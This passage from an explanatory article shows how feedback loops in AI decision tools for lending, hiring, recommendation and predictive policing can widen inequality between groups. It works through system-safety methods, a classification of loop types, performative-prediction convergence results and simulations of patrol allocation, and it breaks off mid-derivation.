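# System safety and feedback loops in AI decision tools: how deployed systems can widen inequality, and how they are analysed

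## What a feedback loop is, and what system safety means

Banks use software to help decide who gets a loan, and they update it using records of whether past borrowers repaid. They never see whether the people they refused would have repaid. If the first version underrates applicants from one district, few of them get loans and build up a repayment record, so the next version has little evidence to correct the mistake. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern in hiring, where employers learn about the skills only of the candidates they hired, and in policing, where crime-prediction software receives records only from the neighbourhoods that officers patrol.

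A decision tool is software, learned from data or written as rules, whose output makes or guides decisions about people. A feedback loop occurs when a tool's decisions change the people, records or officials that supply its later inputs. Loan decisions also involve selective labels, which are outcomes that people can observe only for approved cases, such as whether a borrower repays.

Researchers in two fields study these loops. Work on algorithmic fairness, mostly in computer science, covers whether tools treat groups of people equally and, more recently, what happens to those groups after many rounds of decisions. System safety, a branch of engineering developed from studying accidents in aviation and similar industries, covers how a whole organisation, staff and software together, can stay out of dangerous states.

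### Reinforcing and balancing loops

Suppose two groups of applicants have different approval rates. Call the difference gap(t), in percentage points, where t counts the rounds of decisions. The simplest model of a loop multiplies the gap by a fixed number each time round:

gap(t+1) = g × gap(t)

The gain, g, is the number that the gap is multiplied by in each round. Suppose the gap starts at 10 points. With g = 0.8 it falls to 8 points, then 6.4, and after ten rounds to about 1. With g = 1 it stays at 10, so the loop preserves an old inequality without adding to it. With g = 1.2 it rises to 12, then 14.4, and after ten rounds to about 62. A loop that shrinks a deviation each round is a balancing loop, and one that enlarges it is a reinforcing loop. A reinforcing loop that nothing limits is a runaway loop.

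Unchecked loops are fairly rare because, as the systems analyst Donella Meadows notes in *Places to Intervene in a System* (reprinted in Nonprofit Quarterly), a balancing loop usually starts to act sooner or later. An epidemic, for instance, runs out of people to infect, or people take steps to avoid infection. Meadows also argues that lowering the gain of a reinforcing loop usually works better than strengthening the balancing loops around it, just as a driver going too fast does better to slow down than to ask for stronger brakes. For example, cutting g from 1.2 to 1.05 leaves a gap of 16 points after ten rounds instead of 62, even though the loop is still a reinforcing one.

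In the equation, the loop causes every change in the gap, but in practice other forces affect it too. If incomes are converging, for example, the gap might shrink to 60% of its size each round without the loop, but only to 90% with it. After five rounds, a 10-point gap would be 5.9 points instead of 0.8, so the loop would have made things worse even though the gap shrank. For judging a tool, amplification therefore means that the loop makes a gap larger than it would otherwise have been.

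A single multiplier also doesn't show where a system ends up. Approval rates cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points, so every reinforcing loop of this kind must level off. Pagan and colleagues think where a loop settles matters more than whether it is labelled "reinforcing" or "balancing", and they illustrate this with a simulation. An online platform has 1,000 users in two groups of almost equal size, and members of group 1 are on average more interested in a certain video. The software recommends the video only to users it predicts will like it, and the others leave. A newcomer replaces each user who leaves, and the larger group 1 is, the more likely the newcomer is to belong to it. After 10,000 steps, group 2 has shrunk from 504 users to 89 and stays there, so the system is stable but very unequal. Group 2 was not under-represented at the start, so there was no initial gap for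 the loop to multiply.

In another of their simulations, the loop is beneficial. The software at first underestimates group 2's interest, but each recommendation adds a new, accurate record of what users click on, and the underestimate eventually disappears. The populations are invented, so these simulations show what loops can do but give little evidence of how often real tools do it.

### Two meanings of "feedback"

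Safety engineers and fairness researchers mean different things by feedback. To a safety engineer, feedback is information that returns to a controller about the state of whatever it controls. Engineers want more of it because a controller without it cannot correct itself. Fairness researchers who warn about feedback loops usually mean reinforcing loops. For instance, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

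The older terms "positive" and "negative" feedback add to the confusion. In systems theory, a positive loop is a reinforcing one, whether its effects are good or bad. Elsewhere, people use "negative" to mean harmful. Pagan and colleagues found a survey that describes a "negative feedback loop" in which imprisonment cuts people off from finance and so increases reoffending, although an engineer would call that loop positive.

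Meadows uses feedback in both senses, and the essay illustrates the signal with an anecdote about a subdivision of identical houses. Some had the electricity meter in the basement, and others had it in the front hall, where residents could watch it turn. The households with the meter in the hall reportedly used 30% less electricity, with no change in the price or the rules.

The bank has both problems. Its lending decisions feed a reinforcing loop, and the loop continues because the bank gets no feedback on how the applicants it refused would have repaid. Feedback can also arrive too late. Meadows points out that how much a delay matters depends on how fast the system is changing. A bank that updates its software every quarter but learns about defaults two years later is using outdated information about its customers.

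### Inequality of what?

Inequality can mean a gap between groups in errors, treatment or later outcomes. An error gap exists when, for example, a lending tool refuses creditworthy people in one group more often than in another. A treatment gap is a difference in what the groups receive, such as loans or inspections. An outcome gap is a difference in what happens to them afterwards, such as in their credit, income or health.

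These gaps can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 80 would repay a loan, and in group B, 50 would. The lender accepts 80 people from group A and 40 from group B, then changes its rule to accept 80 from each. A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by 10 points, and a default lowers it by 30.

| | Group A, both rules | Group B, old rule | Group B, new rule |
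|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a loan | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Borrowers who repay | 72 | 32 | 46 |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 8 of 80 (10%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Average change in credit score, whole group | +4.8 | +0.8 | −5.6 |

The new rule cuts the treatment gap from 40 points to zero and the error gap from 26 points to 2, now slightly in group B's favour. But group A's average score pulls ahead by 10.4 points in the year, compared with 4 under the old rule. This is because, with these penalties, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 75%, and only 14 of the 40 extra borrowers repay. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 5 points instead of 30, the extra loans would leave group B's average score slightly higher than under the old rule.

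Early fairness research could not detect this because it judged fairness at a single decision point and treated the applicants as a fixed population, as *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) recounts. Later work let the population respond to the decisions. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) reports a central finding of that work, which is that enforcing fairness at every round may fail to produce it over the whole period, and may even harm the disadvantaged group. The penalty in the example suggests that these outcomes are possible but not certain. A claim that a tool widens inequality needs to specify which gap it refers to and over what period.

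### From failed parts to uncontrolled systems

For a long time, engineers treated safety as preventing breakdowns. They saw an accident as the result of a chain of failures, such as a valve sticking, an alarm staying silent and an operator skipping a step. To prevent accidents, they made each part more reliable or put barriers between one failure and the next.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the main alternative. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that the old assumptions began to fail in the 1970s, when computers started to control industrial systems and those systems became too complex for anyone to foresee every interaction. Software does not wear out, and it contributes to accidents mostly by doing what its developers intended in a setting where that behaviour is unsafe.

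Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with a liquid called ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and gave off gas. A protection system then shut the outlet to the flare, the chimney that burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, the reactor blew up, and the blast and burning pellets hit two people working opposite. Until the vessel burst, the protection devices had all worked as designed. Earlier tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests.

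Leveson's *Safety-III* describes a hospital nurse who did not give a patient a medicine before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, with no ill effect, but this procedure was new and required it. Nobody told the nurse, the usual handover between doctor and nurse did not cover it, and the electronic record did not specify whose task it was. Everyone involved thought someone else was doing it. The same omission happened three times before analysts traced these causes. An investigation that only blamed the nurse for forgetting would have changed nothing.

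Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), therefore treats accidents as failures of control in a whole system. In STAMP, a loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions, and a safety constraint is a condition the system must satisfy to avoid that state. A controller is any person, organisation or program that acts on something to steer it. Every controller works from a process model. A person's process model is their beliefs about the current state of what they control, and a program's is the stored values its calculations rely on. Feedback signals keep the process model up to date.

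Many accidents come from a process model that no longer matches reality. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander in *STPA Introduction*. The lander's legs vibrate as they unfold, and a sensor registers the vibration as touchdown. The computer's process model then wrongly shows the craft on the ground, so the computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air and the lander crashes.

In the bank, the controllers are the software and the credit officers, and the process model is their estimate of who will repay. They get feedback only about the people they accepted, so the estimate can stay wrong for years even when every component works. Managers, auditors, appeal bodies and regulators are also controllers, at higher levels. In STAMP, a diagram called the control structure shows all of these controllers, with control actions running down and feedback running up. Engineers apply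 STAMP mainly through two methods. They use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards before any harm occurs, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to explain an accident afterwards.

STAMP suits the study of inequality for two reasons. Stakeholders decide what counts as a loss, so they can include a widening gap between groups. STAMP also does not require causes to run in a straight line from a first event to a last, so analysts can use it to study feedback loops.

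### How the approach reached AI

Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, made an early link between control engineering and fairness. They started from three kinds of bias that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had distinguished in 1996. Pre-existing bias comes in with the data. Technical bias arises when designers turn people's circumstances into numbers, for example by using arrest records to stand in for crime. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system. Dobbe and colleagues interpret emergent bias as a feedback process in which the tool acts on its environment, receives observations back and updates, so bias can build up with each round. This means that statistics from a single moment cannot show whether a tool is fair, because situations that call for different judgements can produce identical figures. The paper sets out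 a position without testing it. Dobbe and colleagues also warn that societies are harder to model than aircraft, because they change slowly and outside economic forces act on them.

Dobbe (2022) brought Leveson's ideas fully into the study of AI with *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter built on seven lessons from one of Leveson's books. Several of the lessons apply directly to feedback loops. One is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, which the chapter illustrates with predictive policing. Developers may adjust a crime-prediction model until its output passes a fairness test, yet officers still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, and those arrests become the data for the next model. Another lesson is that chains of events cannot adequately describe an accident that involves a whole organisation. A third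 is that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, particularly under pressure to cut costs. Because the drift is predictable, organisations can catch it through audits, investigations and systems for reporting problems. Feedback of this kind helps to control risk, whereas four years earlier Dobbe and colleagues had used the word to describe the problem.

The chapter also lists what any controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act on the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. Dobbe applies this list to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The software informed decisions, but it used illegitimate inputs and had no safeguards or model of how those decisions would affect families. Dobbe does not present the method as neutral. Someone has to define the system's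 boundary and the losses to prevent, and Dobbe warns that doing so always changes or entrenches power relations.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies the argument to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of risks from general-purpose AI by 96 experts. Dobbe objects that the report defines safety largely as the avoidance of harmful outputs and leaves the user out of its definition of a system. Engineers can test a model's reliability, but safety depends on where and how people use it. A highly accurate facial recognition system can help those in power to marginalise a group, while weather models that are sometimes wrong do little harm in aviation, because pilots can check forecasts against live measurements. The bank has no such independent check on the people it refuses. Dobbe credits the report with mentioning system safety, though not in its summary,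 and also calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, a much stronger claim that is not needed to justify looking at whole systems.

Others have since taken up the approach. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on Dobbe to argue that reducing hazards one component at a time may not reduce harm, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies STPA to public-sector AI using algorithm registers, which are governments' published lists of the tools they use. It is still an open question whether the method transfers well. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that engineers specify most software step by step, whereas AI systems often learn their behaviour from examples, and asks whether STAMP's tools need to change as a result. An analyst can check an autopilot against a written specification, but a lending model may not have one, and if the bank retrains the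 model every few months, the system being analysed keeps changing.

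## Where a decision can feed back into a tool

A bank's lending decisions can change who applies for loans, how well off those people are, what their credit files contain, whether they repay and which records the bank uses to build its next model. The remedy for a feedback loop depends on which of these it involves. Correcting errors in credit files, for example, does not help people who have stopped applying. Pagan and colleagues therefore classify loops by the part of the decision process that the decision changes. Their scheme covered every example they found in 24 papers on feedback loops in automated decision-making.

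### Five kinds of loop

The classification starts from a pipeline with these steps:

population → person i → real characteristics θ → features x and outcome y

features x → prediction ŷ → decision d

A bank decides whether to lend to a person i from the population. The person has real characteristics, θ, that matter for the decision, such as the ability to repay. The bank cannot observe θ directly. It sees features x, such as a credit score, and may later see an outcome y, such as repayment. The model turns x into a prediction ŷ, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision d, for example by approving everyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds a cut-off. Once the outcome is known, the pair (x, y) may join the data for training the next model.

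A loop forms when d changes any other step except the calculation of ŷ from x, which only applies the current model.

| Loop | What goes into the step | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The population | Who comes up for a decision (i) | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so its later data come mostly from native speakers. | Representation |
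| Individual | A person | The person's real characteristics (θ) | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions. | Historical |
| Feature | Real characteristics | The recorded features (x) | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. | Measurement |
| Outcome | Real characteristics | The outcome itself (y) | A bank charges a risky-looking borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. | Measurement |
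| Model | Past pairs of features and outcomes | Which pairs the next model learns from | A video platform learns how users react only to the videos it showed them. | Representation |

Representation bias means that the data under-represent part of the population. Historical bias means that the data describe people accurately, but earlier unfair treatment has shaped those people's lives. Measurement bias means that the features or outcomes reflect people's real characteristics less accurately in one group than in another.

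Individual and feature loops are easy to confuse because both show up as a change in x. A video platform's record of how long users watch each kind of video depends on what it recommended, so the record can change even if nobody's tastes have. The right fix depends on which loop is operating. Better records would help if refusing people loans only lowers their credit scores, but if refusals make people poorer, better records would just measure that harm more accurately.

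Two of the loops also depend on how an organisation handles its data. A high interest rate can cause defaults even if the bank never retrains its model, but this becomes an outcome loop only when the bank uses those defaults to train or check a later version. Likewise, a model loop does not arise if every case enters the training data regardless of the decision, though a bank can rarely arrange this because of selective labels.

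Pagan and colleagues use the term "adversarial" for loops in which people respond strategically to a decision rule, whether through honest effort or gaming. If a college publishes its admission criteria and applicants study harder, this is an adversarial individual loop because their real preparation improves. If they only practise the format of the entrance test, it is an adversarial feature loop. Loan applicants may similarly open extra credit lines to look more creditworthy. Pagan and colleagues also note that many papers model a real improvement when their authors seem to mean only a change in appearance.

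Pagan and colleagues find that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias, and the type of loop does not determine whether bias grows. Their simulated video platform shows several of these patterns. In the individual loop, a recommendation increases a user's interest and the lack of one decreases it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average interest starts at 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2, and the two groups drift towards opposite extremes. In the model loop, the software starts with no useful knowledge. Its errors for group 1 soon vanish, but those for group 2 last much longer because it rarely recommends the video to group 2 and so gets little data about them. The bias eventually shrinks, but group 2 gets worse predictions in the meantime.

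The outcome loop is harder to detect. Recommending the video makes a click 20% more likely, and not recommending it makes one 20% less likely. After about 10,000 steps, the software overestimates group 1's real interest by about 0.2 and underestimates group 2's by the same amount. Its predictions still match the clicks in the platform's records, because its recommendations influenced those clicks, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

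### Finding a loop on paper

Analysts can look for loops before they have any data by drawing a causal loop diagram. They write down the quantities that matter and draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction if nothing else changes, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A chain of arrows that returns to its starting point is a loop. The loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and balancing if it has an odd number. This works because each minus sign reverses the direction of a change, and an even number of reversals cancels out.

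For example, the loop that stops a bank from correcting its mistake about applicants from one district looks like this:

estimated default risk → (−) loans granted → (+) repayments on record → (−) estimated default risk

There are two minus signs, so the loop is reinforcing.

Hospitals provide examples of both kinds. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast models that predict death with models that predict whether a patient will soon be back in hospital. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes death more likely. If the hospital retrains the model on those deaths, the loop has no minus signs and is reinforcing. A high predicted risk of readmission, on the other hand, can lead staff to arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well:

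predicted risk → (+) follow-up care → (−) readmissions → (+) predicted risk

This loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing, but it can still do harm. Patients who stayed well because of the extra care will look low-risk in the records. A model trained on those records may stop flagging similar patients, who then lose the care and end up back in hospital.

The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* calls counting signs the "fast way" rather than the "right way", because it is easy to miscount or to put the wrong sign on an arrow. Following a change all the way round the loop in words is a useful check, as University of Leeds' *Longer Feedback Loops* does with a chain of four variables. Signs can also depend on circumstances. If most of the extra borrowers in the bank's district default, more lending raises the estimated risk instead of lowering it, and the loop becomes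 balancing because it has only one minus sign.

A diagram also leaves out how strong each link is, so a gap that grows by 1% a year looks the same as one that doubles. Schaffernicht (2007), in *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, prefers models that can run as simulations and would ban causal loop diagrams from teaching. The objection is sound when the question is how much a loop matters, but a ban seems too strict when the aim is only to list possible loops to investigate.

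### When retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a theory that accounts for the strength of a loop. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The term comes from the philosophy of language, in which saying "I promise" is performative because it makes a promise instead of describing one. As Pagan and colleagues point out, performative prediction can happen through any of the five loops, so the theory is general but does not show which part of the pipeline to fix.

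Let m stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, and D(m) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. Loss is a score for prediction errors, where lower is better. At each retraining, the organisation picks the model that does best on the data its last model produced:

m(t+1) = the model with the lowest average loss on D(m(t))

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. Whether repeated retraining reaches such a model depends on three numbers.

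The sensitivity, ε, measures how strongly the data respond to the model. Formally, the distance between D(m) and D(m′) is at most ε times the distance between m and m′. The distance between the two data distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

The other two numbers describe the loss, which can be pictured as a bowl with the best model at its lowest point. Strong convexity, γ, measures how steeply the sides curve upwards. The steeper the bowl, the less a tilt moves its lowest point. Smoothness, β, limits how much a change in the data or the model can tilt the bowl. Despite the name, a higher β means a less smooth loss, so a given change in the data can have more effect.

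Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

If the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which tilts the bowl by at most εβ and moves its lowest point by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining brings the model closer to its resting point. This ratio is similar to the gain g in the equation for the gap between groups, except that it limits the model's distance from its resting point. With a ratio of 0.5, ten retrainings cut that distance to less than a thousandth of what it was.

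Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model has to predict a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining produces the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for ever. A milder version occurs when navigation apps send so many drivers down a quiet road that it becomes the slow one. Both are balancing loops, so a balancing loop is not necessarily stable.

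Perdomo and colleagues also constructed cases in which retraining fails when any one of the conditions is missing, so the theorem needs all of them, although a particular system that breaks one may still settle. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) found that γ/β is also the threshold for gradient descent, a common training method that improves a model in small steps, and that changing the units of measurement does not avoid this threshold.

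### Stable but unequal

Convergence might sound like good news for fairness, but a model can settle at a very unequal point. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a biased coin, shows this if the two values of its input stand for two groups. Suppose that 55% of group A and 45% of group B would normally pass a training course, and that tutors give more attention to students with better predictions. If the model predicts a pass rate m points above 50% for group A and m points below 50% for group B, the actual pass rates are

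group A: 50 + 5 + 0.4m

group B: 50 − 5 − 0.4m

The first model is trained on old records and predicts pass rates of 55% for group A and 45% for group B, so m is 5. The tutors act on these predictions, and the pass rates become 57% and 43%. The next model is trained on these results and predicts 57% and 43%, and the tutors' response moves the rates to 57.8% and 42.2%. Each retraining closes 60% of the remaining distance to the resting point, where m is 5/(1 − 0.4), or about 8.3, and the pass rates are 58.3% and 41.7%.

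The loop has widened the gap by two-thirds, from 10 points to 16.7. But the predictions now match the pass rates exactly, so an accuracy check would show no error in either group, and retraining the model again would change nothing.

A developer might instead choose the model with the lowest loss after allowing for its influence on students. Perdomo and colleagues call this the performative optimum, and in this example it is worse for equality. Their formula gives an m of 25, so the model predicts pass rates of 75% and 25%, and the actual rates become 65% and 35%. This 30-point gap is three times what it was without the tool. The predictions are too extreme, but their average squared error is slightly lower than at the stable point because outcomes are easier to predict when the groups differ more. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025), which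 studies yes-or-no outcomes, also finds that training a model to allow for its own influence changes how the population develops, and that these effects compound over successive models.

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives two more examples. In the first, a platform must choose one number for all its users. The ideal number is 1 for group a, which makes up 70% of users, and 0 for group b, which makes up the rest. The choice with the lowest average squared error is 0.7, which suits group a much better. Users leave a platform that serves them badly, and in this model the gap between the groups' shares grows by a fifth each round, from 40 points to 48 and then 57.6. After six rounds, group b is gone. A platform split exactly in half would stay that way, but even a slight majority would grow until it took over. The convergence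 guarantee does not cover this system, which stops changing only because group b runs out of members.

In the second example, nobody leaves. People start with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those who start at 0.5 or above are qualified. Everyone tries to raise their score, but group a has far more resources for this than group b. The decision-maker repeatedly raises the cut-off to exclude unqualified people with inflated scores, until it settles at 0.625. At that point, all decisions about group a are correct, but only 88% of those about group b are. The errors are all refusals of qualified people, and they affect nearly a quarter of group b's qualified members.

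Jin and colleagues also found that common fairness methods, such as penalising unequal errors during training, can stop retraining from converging. They propose alternatives that reduce the inequality while keeping the system stable.

### How far the theory applies

The original theorem makes strong assumptions, and later work has relaxed several of them. For example, the theorem assumes that the loss is shaped like a single bowl, but a neural network's loss usually has many dips. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can still converge if the data respond to the model's predictions, not directly to its parameters. This condition is also more realistic, because loan applicants find out whether they got a loan, but few know the parameters of the bank's model. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) proves convergence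 for a more cautious method that trains each new model on the worst plausible variation of the latest data.

The basic theory also assumes that the data change only because of the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let a share α of the data come from sources that the model does not affect, such as changes in the economy. The condition for retraining to work then becomes

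ε < γ/((1 − α)β)

where α is the smallest such share in any round. If at least half of the data always comes from outside, retraining can cope with twice the sensitivity. But the stable point now moves as the outside world changes, so the model has to keep chasing it. Lee and Zrnic show that retraining on the latest data works well when outside conditions change slowly and can do badly when they change fast. For a lender, this means that a sudden recession could leave the model far from its resting point even if the loop itself is weak.

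*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also covers populations that adapt gradually and markets where several organisations use competing models. When a population adapts gradually, this year's data depend on last year's data as well as on the current model. This fits lending better than the original theory does, because people take years to change their finances. Retraining can still converge, but only under stricter conditions.

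There is much less evidence from real tools. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records, but they used a formula to simulate borrowers' responses to the model. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) uses real credit and income data, but its method also takes the performative effect as given. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded how the data change as an organisation deploys one model after another. Such a study would be slow and expensive, might be unethical, and would cover only the models that the organisation tried. Without those records, a bank or public agency cannot work out ε for its own tool, so it cannot use the convergence condition as a safety test.

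Kehrenberg and colleagues think outcome loops are the easiest to study, because the features stay the same and only the outcome responds. Some American school districts, for example, predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. A pupil's past marks do not change after the prediction, so researchers can focus on whether the help changes the chance of graduating. But records from a single model are not enough if every pupil with the same marks gets the same prediction, because they cannot show what would have happened with a different one.

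## Loops through the records: policing, visas and officials' judgements

Many police forces have used crime-prediction software to choose where to patrol. Officers on patrol record offences that nobody would otherwise have reported, and the software uses those records in its next prediction. In Pagan and colleagues' classification, this is a model loop. Visa offices can have a similar loop, but there an official sees the software's rating before deciding, so the rating can affect the official's judgement as well as how closely they examine an application.

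### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined what crime-prediction software would do with police drug records from Oakland, California. Bias in police records cannot be detected from the records alone, because they leave out unrecorded crimes. Lum and Isaac therefore used a 2011 national health survey and a synthetic population (a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics) to independently estimate how many people in each square of a city grid used illegal drugs.

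Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland. But in 2010, the mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into the algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, which had published its method. The method comes from earthquake research, where one tremor makes others nearby more likely:

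predicted crime rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes, of kωe^(−ω × time since the crime)

Here μ is the area's background rate, k is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. The formula does not include race or income. But it counts only recorded crimes, so an area where police record more offences gets a higher prediction even if its residents commit no more of them.

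For each day of 2011, the algorithm flagged the squares with the highest predicted rates. Police following it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

The software reproduced this disparity from existing police data. There was no feedback loop in that run, because extra patrols added nothing to the records. Lum and Isaac tested a loop in a second run by adding 20% to the crimes recorded in each flagged square and including the extra crimes in later forecasts. The forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the flagged squares. However, the 20% was an assumption, and the second run measured predicted crime, not the racial make-up of the people targeted. The study therefore estimates the inequality that the software would inherit,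 but not how much a loop would add.

Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, a group that does statistical work on human rights. The study used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on the police data. Lum argues that the same problem affects any model trained on uncorrected police records. About 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The second run's result also does not depend on where drug users live.

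The objection about drug crime still matters for the size of the loop. Officers find most drug offences by looking for them, whereas burglary victims usually call the police themselves. The loop depends on patrols generating records, so it should be much stronger for drugs than for burglary.

### Why a small difference can grow

Ensign and Friedler explain the loop with a model in which an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured according to whether the crime was in area A or area B. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and its colour determines which area a police officer patrols. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added. No ball is added for the area without a patrol.

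Let a and b be the numbers of records in the two areas, and let λA and λB be the chances that a patrol finds a crime. The officer goes to A with probability a/(a + b), so the average numbers of new records per day are

new records in A = λA × a/(a + b)

new records in B = λB × b/(a + b)

Dividing the second line by the first gives

(new records in B)/(new records in A) = (λB × b)/(λA × a)

This means that whenever a grows by a small percentage, b grows by λB/λA times that percentage. Adding up these small steps from starting values a₀ and b₀ gives a power law for the average path:

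b = b₀ × (a/a₀)^(λB/λA)

Suppose police send patrols to areas A and B in proportion to each area's recorded crimes, and every crime a patrol finds adds a record. Each area starts with ten records, and patrols find a crime 12% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B. If police allocated patrols in proportion to those rates, A would get 12/22 of them, or about 55%. But by the time A has 1,000 records, B has about 464 (10 × 100^(10/12)), so A gets 68% of the patrols.

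| Records in A | Records in B | A's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 30 | 25 | 55% |
| 100 | 68 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 464 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 3,162 | 76% |
| 1,000,000 | 146,780 | 87% |

A's share reaches the correct level when A has about 30 records, then keeps rising. Ensign and Friedler prove that it eventually approaches 100% if A has any more crime than B, even if the rates are 11% and 10%. But in this example, the rise is so slow that A's share does not reach 90% until A has more than five million records. The share rises much faster when the crime rates differ more. With rates of 20% and 10%, A would get 91% of patrols at 1,000 records, although its correct share is 67%.

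If the two areas have equal crime rates, the exponent is 1, and the ratio of b to a stays the same on average. This is like a gain of 1 in the simple model of a gap between groups, except that chance also matters. A few chance finds in A bring more patrols to A, and nothing moves the split back towards half. Ensign and Friedler show that A's final share follows a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on the starting numbers of records. With one record each, every final split is equally likely. With ten each, A's final share lies between 39% and 61% about two-thirds of the time.

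Old records matter even more if the areas start with unequal numbers of them. If A has 30 records and B has 10, A ends up with 75% of patrols on average, even though both have the same amount of crime. The software never corrects this imbalance because it gets too few records from B.

Ensign and Friedler also ran the model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the neighbourhood with the most drug records, 609, to each of two others. One had 379 records and the other, chosen at random, had 7. Based on estimated drug use, the first neighbourhood should have received 57% of patrols in one comparison and 61% in the other. Its share approached 100% in both over 1,000 simulated days.

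The random neighbourhood was an extreme case because the first neighbourhood started with 99% of the records. The simulation also gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. This makes the loop faster than in the table above, because the total number of records stops growing and each new find changes the shares more.

### Reports from residents, and a correction

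Police records also include crimes that residents report, and these arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Let w be the weight of officers' finds in the data and 1 − w the weight of residents' reports, and suppose for now that reports match the true crime rates. A's share of records, x, settles where new records arrive in the same proportion as the existing ones:

x = [wλA·x + (1 − w)λA] / [w(λA·x + λB(1 − x)) + (1 − w)(λA + λB)]

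With crime rates of 12% and 10% and equal weights, x is 56.8%, about two points above the correct share. If officers' finds get 90% of the weight, x is 71%. Reports therefore stop the loop from running away, but some error remains unless officers' finds get no weight or the two areas have the same crime rate.

Residents' reports may also be misleading. Lum and Isaac point out that people report less crime where they trust the police less. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but residents report half of it in A and a quarter in B. Software that allocated patrols in proportion to these reports alone would send two-thirds of them to A, even without a feedback loop.

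The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *Bias in algorithms* (2022) includes a chapter on feedback loops that simulates predictive policing. The simulation included low and uneven reporting rates and differences in how easily police detect crimes, according to the summary *EU Fundamental Rights Agency report on AI algorithm biases*. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, quotes the agency's warning that a simple simulation "cannot reflect reality and all its complexities", since police consider many other things before sending out a patrol. The agency still recommends assessing such tools before deployment and regularly afterwards, because bias may develop only once a tool's output becomes data for its next version.

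Ensign and Friedler propose a correction for the records that patrols generate. Suppose A gets 68 of every 100 patrols. At the rates above, officers find about 8.2 crimes in A and 3.2 in B, so A appears to have more than two and a half times as much crime. The correction keeps each find with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. It therefore keeps 32% of the finds from A and 68% of those from B, which leaves about 2.6 and 2.2. Their ratio is 12 to 10, the same as the ratio of the true rates. This works for any split x, because the average numbers of records kept are

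from A: x × λA × (1 − x)

from B: (1 − x) × λB × x

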